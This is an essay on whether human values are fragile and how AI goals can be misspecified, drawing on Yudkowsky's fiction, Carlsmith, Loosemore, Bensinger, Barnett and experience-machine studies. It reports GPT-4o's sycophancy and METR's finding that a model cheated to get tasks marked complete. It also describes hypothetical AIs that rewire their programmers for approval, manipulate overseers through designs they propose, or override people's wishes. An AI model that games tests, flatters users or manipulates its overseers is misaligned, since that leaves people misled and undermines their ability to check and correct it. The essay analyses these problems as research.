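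Moorhouse and MacAskill think the one easygoing view in the table has serious problems. Under that view, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, adding a single happy solar system would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one. The view may also favour extinction if it puts no limit on how bad things can get.

The argument covers only views that can rank every pair of futures and put numbers on the differences. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks that a world of monks and a world of explorers are both good, that neither is better, and that they aren't equally good either. Many people probably think this way, but holding this view doesn't protect them from a future that is clearly worse than both.

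### How wrong is slightly wrong?

In 2019, the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned how fragile human values are. She thought designers could do much better than the hypothetical designers who leave out boredom. A hundred people could spend a hundred years describing what matters, or a machine could learn from many examples of people flourishing. She compared the problem to generating faces. A face drawn from written rules might well lack something important, but programs that learn from photographs produce faces that look right. She also observed that Yudkowsky's examples are a very particular kind of small difference, since each removes one crucial value completely.

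Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares later replied that a program trained to produce typical faces isn't searching for the most facelike image possible, and that he expected such a search to produce something that looked nothing like a face. Another commenter answered that nobody uses such programs that way. Both points seem right. Grace's comparison supports the view that a learned goal needn't leave out anything obvious, while Soares's reply concerns what happens when a machine pursues that goal far beyond the examples it learned from.

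In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined value fragility as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future intensely optimized for one agent's values will be poor by the other's. The claim applies between people as well as between people and machines. If it were always true, a person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to a neighbour who disagreed about the importance of, say, solitude.

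Carlsmith gives cases in which the claim is false. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be perfectly satisfied by a future full of them. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering will be fairly content with any future without it, even a universe of rocks. He also thinks the paperclip maximizer is a misleading example, because its goal is completely different from human values rather than slightly different. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness might behave much like a helpful one, at least until it could do things far outside ordinary experience.

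A reader of Carlsmith's essay explained this with a short proof. Suppose a proxy is within a small amount, *e*, of true value in every possible situation. If a machine picks the situation with the highest proxy score, the true value there is at most *e* below that score. The true value of the best situation is at most *e* above that same score, because its own proxy score can't be higher. The situation the machine picks is therefore at most 2*e* worse than the best one, however powerfully the machine optimizes. A goal leads to disaster only if it is badly wrong somewhere, usually in situations so unusual that nobody checked them.

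In an ordinary town, happiness and human ties go together, so a machine that measured only happiness would seem to have people's values almost right. Leaving out human ties was always a large error, but nobody could see it until the machine could make hermits happy.

The loss also depends heavily on how hard the machine optimizes. A reviewer of Grace's essay argued that the same flawed goal is less dangerous in a *quantilizer*, a machine that picks at random from the options that score well instead of taking the best one. Suppose that true value is *h* × *t*, the machine scores options only by happiness, and every division of the ten units is equally likely at the start. On average, the machine keeps 67% of the best possible value if it picks at random from the happiest half of the options, and 19% if it picks from the happiest tenth. If it takes the single happiest option, it keeps nothing.

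Carlsmith adds that a little kindness towards others' values could make a large difference, especially if an AI can get nearly everything it wants with few resources. If it set aside one of the ten units for human ties, the outcome would score 9 × 1 = 9 out of 25, or 36%, instead of nothing. Another reader suggested that agents might want others to control their own share of the future, so small disagreements about how to live would do little harm. But the kindness has to include letting people decide for themselves, or at least reserving something they would have chosen. The benefactors in the stories are kind in their own way, but they spend the whole budget as they think best.

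### The stories as sums and products

The world of "Failed Utopia #4-2" looks more like a sum of values than a product. The AI leaves people their health, memories and personalities, and gives them work and partners they may come to love. Separating the sexes reduces human ties sharply, but not to zero, and new ones will form. Even if ties and happiness multiply, a world with half the ties and a tenth more happiness keeps 55% of its former value. Stephen has lost people nobody can replace, which is terrible for him, but the story gives little reason to think that everything else in his life will be worthless without them.

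Caroline talks as if the values in a life were multiplied together, so that losing one leaves almost nothing. In Cyberspace she has youth, fame and any pleasure she asks for, but none of it is worth much to her because nothing depends on what she does. Yet she has also found rivals and a sport she excels at, and most of the other inhabitants seem to want to stay. For them, purpose may be one good among several. The wireheads fit the multiplication model better, since they have as much pleasure as they can find and almost nothing else, and a pluralist may consider their lives close to worthless.

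The aliens in Williams's novel best illustrate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The First Law gives their lives no weight, so Prime Intellect reduces them to the lowest possible level for a tiny gain in human safety. This would be a catastrophe even if the values of separate goods simply add up, because the machine left out four hundred inhabited worlds.

In "Three Worlds Collide", the Super Happies treat human values as a sum. They take away pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, leave the rest in place and add some new pleasures, so they conclude that humans are better off. People who refuse the offer suspect that the parts interact. Courage may need something to fear, and love may be shallower in someone who can't be heartbroken. If so, removing pain also reduces other goods the Super Happies meant to keep, though perhaps not to zero.

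The Confessor could justify his order without believing that human value is fragile. Suppose the human future would contain ten trillion lives, and the aliens' changes would make each only 1% worse. The total loss would equal the value of 100 billion lives, far more than the fifteen billion people he expects to kill. This calculation assumes that small losses to many people can add up to outweigh the deaths of fewer, which many people would reject. They would need a stronger reason to destroy Huygens, such as the belief that the altered humans would lose most of what makes life worth living.

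## Whether a machine that understands the wish would still grant it badly

All the losses in those calculations start with a machine pursuing a goal its makers never really wanted. Many people doubt a superintelligence would do this. They think a mind clever enough to remake the world could also work out what people meant, and would do that instead.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, used this objection against a family of scenarios. In the title scenario, a machine told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. In a similar scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would doubt the sanity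 of a person who seriously proposed this, yet MIRI calls the machine superintelligent.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made the same complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had described an AI that learns from photographs to value smiling human faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human being.

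### A machine that knows it makes mistakes

Loosemore mainly argues that any machine this capable would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, and new information may overturn its beliefs. It also has to cut its searches short, so its conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.

Suppose the programmers tell this machine that a faulty design would produce exactly the dopamine plan. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he thinks no coherent mind could act on it while knowing how often its own reasoning errs.

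Loosemore also discusses "checking code", a part of the machine that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had recommended something similar, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most easily by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore answers that a machine required to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone.

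Each is right about a different design. If the machine must ask before every action, it can't rewire people without asking first. But if it is designed to maximize its programmers' approval, rewiring the programmers is a very effective way to do that.

Loosemore expects even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as what he calls a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many weak considerations jointly settle each decision, roughly as they do in a human brain. He adds that about seven billion minds of this kind already exist, whereas nobody has built a rigidly logical one with general human abilities. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he is more cautious and says only that the rebuilt machine would "(probably)" be safer.

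A reply to him, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, separates doubts about beliefs from doubts about goals. Suppose the nanny's goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a state it extracted from training examples. The programmers could convince it that it has miscalculated a dose, which is a mistake about how to reach the goal, but not that brain chemistry is the wrong thing to aim at, because it doesn't treat its goal as a belief that could be false. Similarly, a chess program can discover that a move loses, but not that it should let a six-year-old win.

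Loosemore's argument therefore works if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers intend, because their protest is then excellent evidence that it is failing. If its goal is to produce a certain brain chemistry, their protest is evidence only that they are upset. The machine's intelligence doesn't determine which of these goals it has.

In a related argument among readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2", one reader thought a literal-minded genie would be very unnatural. To interpret a request, a genie has to model the speaker, and if it can find the plain meaning of a sentence, it can find the obvious implications too. If someone asks where his keys are and hears "look behind you", he knows that the speaker is telling him where they are. It would take special effort to build a machine that understood the words but not what the speaker meant by them.

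Another reader replied that a genie could simply care about the wording of a request, without malice. A third offered a real example, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer without guessing what the programmer meant, so the programmer has to spell everything out.

The first reader seems right about machines that take orders in ordinary English. But the AI that separates Stephen Grass from his wife understands his objection completely, and its goal is part of how it works rather than a sentence it has to interpret.

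### Knowing and caring

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in a reply known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but denies that this understanding would make it want the same thing.

Bensinger argues that a machine built to do what people mean could still grant wishes badly, because its programmers have to define that goal before the machine can understand it. He assumes they first write a fairly simple AI, the "seed", which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed doesn't yet understand what people mean, so the programmers have to define "what people mean" in terms it can already use. If they get the definition slightly wrong, the mistake stays in the goal as the machine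 improves. Once the machine is clever enough to see the mistake, it has no reason to correct it, because it is still pursuing the goal as they defined it.

A superintelligence may come to understand what its programmers wanted, but they can't ask it how to write the seed AI it grows from, because they have to write the seed first.

Bensinger also doubts that teaching a machine to understand meaning is easier than teaching it values, since working out what sentences mean might turn out to be thousands of separate problems with no common solution. He expects ability to develop faster than good motives because intelligence helps with almost any goal, while caring about people helps with very few. A machine also soon gets evidence when its predictions are bad, but nothing in nature corrects bad ethics.

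In the discussion of Bensinger's essay, someone suggested keeping a clever machine isolated and asking it to design a safe one. A commenter objected that a machine able to design an AI that people would be happy with must understand people well enough to predict what they will do with its design. It could therefore offer whichever design led them to serve its own ends. The reply was that people could check the design before using it. That works for some problems, such as factoring a huge number, where anyone can multiply the factors to check the answer. Checking the design of a mind cleverer than the people checking it would be much harder.

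Bensinger shows that a machine could understand people without caring about what they want, but he doesn't show how likely this is. His argument also assumes that the machine gets its goal before it understands people. Prime Intellect fits this pattern, since Lawrence writes its Laws years before it learns enough about people to see what is wrong with those Laws.

### A future the wisher would not regret

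Another approach is to let the wisher judge the outcome. In the comments on "Failed Utopia #4-2", a reader challenged others to find the flaw in wishing for a future in which he did not regret the wish. He specified that "he" meant himself as he was at that moment, but informed about every aspect of that future.

Without this definition, the wish fails because, as other readers suggested, the genie could remove his capacity for regret or kill him. The Outcome Pump's Regret Button has a similar weakness, because the pump avoids futures in which someone presses the button, not futures that would make someone want to. Yudkowsky notes that the user can never remember pressing it.

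The reader later explained that in his version, the AI would contain a model of him as he was when he made the wish. Before acting, it would describe each possible future to the model from many points of view, and reject any future that made the model regret the wish. A plan to kill the real man would fail because the model would hear about it and object. If Stephen had made such a wish, the AI could not have sent him to Mars, because the plan would have horrified him beforehand, even if he would be content ten years later.

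But no one could take in a whole future. If the model spent just one minute on each of eight billion people, it would need about 15,000 years without sleep. The reader proposed using many copies, each considering a different part, but then no copy would know the whole, and some futures are objectionable only as a whole. For example, a copy that heard only about the adults at the Babyeaters' feast might think it was a pleasant family dinner.

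Another commenter described the alternative as a dilemma. The AI could enlarge the model's mind until it understood everything, but a person's way of thinking is part of his character, so the enlarged model might no longer judge as he would. Or the AI could leave out whatever he couldn't understand, but those facts might be the ones that mattered. To choose, the AI would have to know which changes to his mind he would accept, and he may not be able to judge that without experiencing them.

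It is also possible that no future would pass. One reader imagined the AI freezing the whole population and searching until it ran out of energy. The man who proposed the wish suggested a deadline, after which the AI would choose the future he would regret least. That would prevent an endless search, but he might still greatly regret the best option found by then.

At the other extreme, the wish might be too easy to satisfy. One reader suggested that the genie vanish and erase all memory of the wish. Someone objected that the fully informed wisher would still know what had happened. The first reader replied that the wisher would be relieved, because no change is a good result when the genie is hostile. So the wish may protect the wisher from disaster without getting him anything he wanted.

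The wish protects only the person who makes it, which is its largest gap. The programmer in "Failed Utopia #4-2" might have looked at the two planets, decided that people would be happier there and had no regrets. Stephen's regret would have counted only if the programmer cared about it.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written five years before the story, proposes a way of consulting everyone. It begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A genie that gave him box A would do as he asked without helping him.

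An AI built on this idea would work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where people's improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky lists four such conditions.

| What the AI imagines | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| People know more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| They think faster | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds a much simpler one after another week's thought |
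| They are more like the people they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also wants to outgrow hatred, and would then be horrified by the idea |
| They have grown up further together | People develop their views among others, not alone in a padded cell |

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would immediately accept the point about the boxes, so the distance is short. If it were long, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

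The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if each clear preference counted as 1 and each muddled one as 0.1, then in every hundred people the minority would have a total weight of 10 and the majority 6.

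It would also need much more agreement to act than to refrain. In Yudkowsky's example, people's extremely distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

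This caution would probably have prevented the separation in "Failed Utopia #4-2". Almost everyone objects strongly to it, and a claim that wiser versions of them would approve rests on a long and uncertain extrapolation. The same caution would have ruled out the Super Happies' offer as a single package.

An AI designed to extrapolate a person's volition could still go wrong. Yudkowsky admits that a procedure doesn't count as extrapolation just because its designer says so. A designer could replace the person with a potted plant, read its waving leaves as the person's wishes and still call the procedure an extrapolation. Less absurd procedures could also disagree with each other. In a later discussion, one commenter said he would make a person wiser by sending him to LessWrong, and another pointed out that someone else would send him to church. The person might want different things depending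 on where he was sent, so the AI would need some way to choose between the two results.

Another worry in the same discussion was that the AI would replace people's judgement with that of someone who doesn't exist. Yudkowsky sees this danger in ordinary life, where he says nobody should try to work out a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He also wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. But he thinks different precautions apply to genies. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred with a bullet and killing him with a genie that carries out his fatal wish, even if Fred ignored the genie's warning and angrily ordered it to go ahead.

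This is reasonable for a wish that would kill Fred. But it lets the machine override people on the grounds that it knows them better than they know themselves, as happens to Stephen. Yudkowsky's AI would try to find out what Stephen would want, whereas the AI in the story tries only to make him happy, but Stephen couldn't tell from inside his cell which one he was dealing with.

One critic proposed a simpler method, in which an AI that needs to know what people will want in a thousand years waits that long and asks them. This avoids guessing what wiser people would say and suits decisions that can wait, but it doesn't help a patient who will die next week of a disease the AI could cure.

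Coherent extrapolated volition is also only a proposal for what an AI should aim at. Yudkowsky thought this was the easiest part of the problem to explain, and that the hard part was giving an AI any stable goal without accidentally wiping out humanity. The AI in the story already knows how people would have wished to program it, which is close to what his procedure was meant to find, but it doesn't have the goal of acting on that knowledge.

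### Machines that learn what people mean first

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can discuss an ethical problem in ordinary English, which no machine could do when Bensinger wrote his essay. They learn by predicting large amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. The models therefore learn a good deal about what people mean before anyone settles how they should behave, which reverses the order Bensinger assumed.

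In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should therefore think the problem easier than they once did. His claim concerns what they called the value identification problem, which is how to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to optimize it safely. He doesn't claim that they ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

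Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from stating them openly. A machine might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, and he thought they were already close to an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a similar model whether any described outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as the function that MIRI had thought would be very hard to write. A separate machine would still have to care about the answers.

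Barnett supported his reading of MIRI's earlier position with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares called the broom that floods the room in the Mickey Mouse version of the sorcerer's apprentice story "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. He explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron.

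Barnett also considers whether an average person's judgement is good enough. He points out that in the essay on the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky wanted the wish to include all the judgements the son would make, not those of an ideal being. A model that judges about as well as an ordinary person meets that standard. But a burning building is a familiar situation, and a superintelligence would face choices that no ordinary person has ever considered.

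Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty had always been getting something into the machine's preferences rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values matters, he argued, because it means more has to go into the preferences and makes it easier to get wrong. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that Yudkowsky had missed his distinction.

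Bensinger, of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, well before it could match people in general scientific ability. But he didn't think this solved a major part of the problem, and he asked for specific ways it would help. One commenter suggested making systems reason in written language so that people could read their reasoning.

Another commenter made Barnett's point in terms of information. A complicated goal takes many bits to specify, but a programmer with a language model needs only a short instruction to ask it what is good. Bensinger objected that a programmer could also write a short instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Others replied that the comparison is unfair because a person on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision,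 whereas the model could be part of the machine that makes it.

A calculation shows what each side has right. Suppose a full description of someone's values takes 1,000 bits. A designer guessing blindly would have about a one in 10^301 chance of finding it. But if a machine has already learned a million concepts, and "what this person values" is one of them, 20 bits are enough to point to it instead of 1,000.

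But some of the other concepts are very similar, such as "what this person will praise" or "what people say is good". Pointing to one of these also takes 20 bits, and in everyday situations following any of them leads to much the same actions. A developer who rewards a model for good behaviour could give it any of them as a goal, and might not notice which until the model faced a situation where they led to different actions.

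Some commenters questioned whether preferences and predictions are really separate in a language model. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people want and doesn't also prefer it. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but that a powerful AI would have to care *robustly*, meaning that it would care about little else, apply its values correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when it optimized much harder. The last two conditions matter most for judging the evidence, because good behavior in familiar situations doesn't show that a machine meets either of them.

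In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to behave well doesn't determine what it will want once it has more options. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, yet people now drink sodas with sweeteners that contain none. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences and to kill everyone in pursuing them. On this view, Stephen's world is far too optimistic, because its AI did end up caring about human happiness.

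The analogy with evolution shows that training can produce preferences its designer didn't intend. But evolution selected for only one thing, with no one inspecting the creatures or explaining anything to them. Developers can test and retrain a model many times, and they start with one that already has the concepts they want it to use. This improves their chances of producing the preferences they intend, though they might still teach the model only to pass their tests.

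*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange or slightly flawed motives would be a problem in some systems, but argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. The most important motives would then be those that make it reject options for going rogue, and its other motives could contain more errors without causing a disaster. Stephen would have been safe with an AI that had a very odd idea of happiness, as long as it reliably refused to move anyone without permission.

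### What current systems have done

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and that this had probably contributed to the problem.

GPT-4o's flattery resembles what happens in the stories. Ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and the two usually agree, but people also give high ratings to answers that please them. Prime Intellect has a similar fault when it grants wishes. GPT-4o could presumably have explained why praising a friend's hopeless business plan is unkind, so the flattery is better evidence of misdirected training than of poor understanding.

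Users complained as soon as they noticed the flattery, though, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. Neither Lawrence nor Stephen's programmer gets that chance. Crude flattery is also easy to notice, and a model that flattered people more skilfully might have stayed in use for much longer.

In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of the ability of a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Cheating here means getting a task marked as complete in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a model that completes 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest has a success rate of 70% if cheating counts as success and 50% if it doesn't.

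METR's finding supports the older worry about proxies, because the model met the test's stated criterion without doing what the test was for. It also shows that skill with language isn't enough to prevent this. But a test result alone can't show whether a model knew it was cheating. It may have misread an ambiguous instruction, or it may have understood what the designers wanted and passed the test another way. Only the second would be knowing without caring. The model also wasn't trying to do people good against their will, so it is closer to the Outcome Pump than to any of the benefactors.

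Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance and relies mainly on the model's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. It also asks the model not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording.

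These documents evidently rest on the view that no short goal captures what people want, and they rely on the model to fill in what the text leaves out, as a friend would. That makes them very different from a wish for human happiness with 107 precautions attached. Lawrence could not have written a document like these in 1988, because no machine could have understood it.

Describing a developer's goals to a model can't make the model share them. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter people when the company released the GPT-4o update. Lawrence fails because he can't correct his machine, and Anthropic's request about oversight addresses that problem. The request will help only if the model follows it even when it has a reason not to. Good behaviour while people can easily correct the model is weak evidence that it will.

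## Readers who would accept these futures

Almost nine in ten of the people in "Failed Utopia #4-2" ask the AI to die, but many of the story's readers thought the AI had made people's lives better. One called its world an epic improvement on the present and on nearly every utopia they had read about. Another struggled to think of a reason not to prefer it to life today. A third asked what was supposed to be bad about it, since men and women could meet again in a few decades if they wanted to. Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, wrote that Yudkowsky had forgotten to mention that two weeks later Stephen and everyone else were deliriously happy.

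Other readers would have hated it. One would miss video games, the internet and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Another wrote that his possessions were part of who he was, so an AI that took them away would have nearly killed him, and losing his wife and friends would be even worse.

One commenter asked for a vote between this world and an Earth where magic kept living standards at their 2009 level forever and preserved old age, death, poverty and the limits of human intelligence. The vote has no usable count, because nobody announced a result and it is hard to tell which later comments answer the question. More than a dozen people in the thread said they would accept the world or saw little wrong with it. But the thread has 267 comments, many of them by the same few people, and one long branch is an argument about free speech and Nazis.

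These readers were also unusual. In Scott Alexander's survey of LessWrong users later in 2009, 160 of the 166 respondents were men. Yudkowsky wondered whether women would have been as quick to defend a version of the story about Helen and her new companion. Many of his readers already hoped to live for centuries, and the AI gives everyone a body that doesn't age. They also hadn't just lost a wife or a daughter, so they could consider the advantages more calmly than Stephen.

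Yudkowsky expected people to disagree with him about utopia, but he found these particular disagreements "a bit shocking". He suspected some readers were being contrarian and would have attacked the same world if he had called the story "Successful Utopia #4-2". He could have tested this by showing half his readers the other title. One reader asked how much evidence it would take for him to drop this suspicion and conclude that his own belief was wrong.

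One simpler explanation is that Yudkowsky had convinced his readers that a superintelligence was much more likely to do something far worse, so they saw a planet of healthy people with loving partners as a lucky escape. Another reader reminded him that people often settle for whatever meets most of their needs instead of holding out for the best option. Stephen's world offers survival, happiness and worthwhile goals, which is enough for such people.

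### Better than what?

Much of the disagreement was about what to compare Stephen's world with. Suppose someone gives four futures these scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Future | Score |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 |
| The world of 2009 | 10 |
| Stephen's world | 30 |
| The best attainable future | 1,000 |

On these numbers, Stephen's world is three times as good as 2009 but has only 3% of the value people could have had. A reader who calls it a huge improvement and an author who calls it a failure could agree on every number in the table. One reader noticed that people were counting the gain over the present but not the shortfall from the best future.

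Yudkowsky himself said he would probably press a button that instantly swapped the present for Stephen's world, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to build a better AI. In the second reason, Stephen's world is a starting point for reaching a better future. If humanity had a 10% chance of reaching the best future from 2009 and a 30% chance from Mars, with extinction otherwise, the swap would raise the expected score from 100 to 300. That 200-point gain is much larger than the 20-point difference between life in 2009 and life on Mars.

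The extra time might not help as much as he hoped. One commenter expected that when people who didn't age were ready to try again, they would remember how badly the first AI had turned out, but thought that surviving it might also make them overconfident.

The poll could not measure any of this, because its second option kept the world at 2009 standards forever. A vote for Stephen's world might mean only that the voter didn't want endless poverty and ageing, and it wouldn't show what the voter thought of the separation. If a man values perpetual youth at 50 points and losing his wife at −20, he gains 30 by accepting both, but he would still much rather stay young with her.

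Another reader accused Yudkowsky of cheating, arguing that trapping people makes almost anything a dystopia. The reader proposed bringing the companions to an otherwise unchanged Earth, and argued that everyone would be better off with more kinds of people to love. Some marriages would still come under strain, but nobody would be forcibly separated from a daughter. The proposal suggests that at least some of the story's defenders liked the companions more than the conditions imposed with them.

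In the same thread, a reader called Steven suggested the word "mehtopia" for any future that is much better than the present but much worse than it could be. Yudkowsky liked the word and applied it to his story, but Steven didn't think Stephen's world was good enough to qualify. The guards in the air stop only lethal violence, and bodies repair any lesser injury, so people with unchanged natures could go on hurting each other indefinitely.

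### Readers who sided with the Super Happies

According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan wiki about storytelling, one of the most common reactions to "Three Worlds Collide" is that the "Normal Ending", in which humanity accepts the bargain, is better than the "True Ending". This is an impression of what fans say rather than a survey. Someone could also prefer the "Normal Ending" and still think the bargain terrible, because avoiding it leads to fifteen billion deaths.

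Some readers endorsed the Super Happies' deal. One would have taken it even with a guarantee that destroying the star would keep the Super Happies away for good. Another thought it wasn't so bad, as long as people lost their pain without becoming wireheads and the infants were never conscious. When someone asked who would want a life entirely free of pain and sorrow, a reader answered that the Super Happies spend theirs exploring the universe and learning, and added, "I could go for that."

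One reader partly defended even the infant-eating. He saw nothing inherently wrong with eating human meat if it was safe and nobody had died for it, and he was curious to taste meat grown from his own cells. This is very different from wanting to have infants and eat them, but it shows that people can react differently to the part of the offer that seems easiest to reject.

In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the instalment before the endings, other readers wanted to blow up the star where the ships had met. One proposed waiting a week before the explosion so that a Super Happy fleet could pass through to the Babyeaters' worlds. This reader wanted the Super Happies to save the Babyeaters' children but leave humans as they were.

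### The experience machine

We can't separate a person's reasons for accepting or refusing a future from comments under a story alone. Philosophers have tried to separate such reasons with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick supposed that a user connected to the machine in a tank would believe that everything was really happening, and that she could come out every two years to choose her next set of experiences.

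If people care only about how their lives feel from the inside, they should all want to connect to Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thought they would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not only to feel as though they have done them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality that other people didn't make.

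Nozick then added two machines that philosophers discuss less often. A transformation machine would turn the user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would make whatever difference to the world she would have made herself. He thought people would still feel that something was missing, because they want to live their own lives rather than have machines do it for them. Caroline makes nearly the same complaint about Prime Intellect, which works much like a result machine that anyone can use.

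But people might refuse to connect for reasons other than valuing reality. They may worry that the machine will break down, feel they can't abandon their children, or prefer the life they have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the last possibility by reversing the choice. He asked small groups of American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along. They could stay connected or wake up in their real lives, which he described differently to each group.

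In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, most of the students who read Nozick's scenario refused the machine, and some gave reasons the scenario was supposed to exclude, such as a fear that the machine might fail. To reduce such distractions, Weijers then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his life in reality and half in a machine, so that neither life was the familiar one. Nearly all of the stranger's best experiences had happened in the machine. Students had to say which life he should choose from then on, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine worked.

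In 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's experience machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences and another that improves how well a person functions in the real world.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay connected; no details of real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay connected; in reality, a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
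| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay connected; in reality, a prisoner | 87% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Connect to Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Connect a stranger who has lived half his life each way | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Connect to Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Take the functioning pill | 89% |

People's answers vary so much between versions of the thought experiment that their refusal of Nozick's experience machine can't by itself refute hedonism. When Weijers removed the influence of people's preference for the life they already have, a majority no longer rejected the machine. Far more people also accepted an experience pill than the machine, although both offer pleasure, so part of the resistance seems to be to the machine's tank and electrodes.

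But the results don't support hedonism either. About half of De Brigard's students chose to leave a pleasant machine for a real life they knew nothing about. Very few would have done so if they cared only about pleasure, or if they were only clinging to the familiar. Hindriks and Douven's comparison of two pills supports the same conclusion, since the pills are equally easy to take and far more people wanted the one that worked in the real world. The roughly even split among De Brigard's students could mean that half of people care about reality and half don't, or that nearly everybody cares about it somewhat.

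Professional philosophers are more firmly against entering the experience machine. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 13% said they would enter it and 77% said they wouldn't. The survey wasn't a replication of earlier work, because it used a single short question and didn't try to remove the preference for the familiar. Philosophers have also usually been taught the thought experiment as an argument against hedonism.

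The experiments apply more to the stories about wireheads and people in simulated worlds, who have given up some contact with reality, than to Stephen's story. Stephen hasn't given up that contact, because his companion is a real person, his new planet is real, and he and his neighbours will have to do real work. Someone who refused Nozick's machine for all three of Nozick's reasons could still accept life on Mars. Stephen does lose particular people and any say in the matter, but the experience machine wasn't designed to test the value of either.

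### Whether people just prefer what they have

*Status quo bias* is a preference for how things are now just because they are that way. The economist Jack Knetsch demonstrated it in the 1980s by giving some students a coffee mug and others a bar of chocolate, then letting them swap. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had, while a third group, free to choose either item, split almost evenly.

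In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test*, a way to detect this bias in ethical arguments. The test is to ask someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is at or near the best possible. She may be right, but she has to explain why, and if she can't, there is reason to suspect that she prefers the level only because she is used to it. Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in proposals to raise human intelligence.

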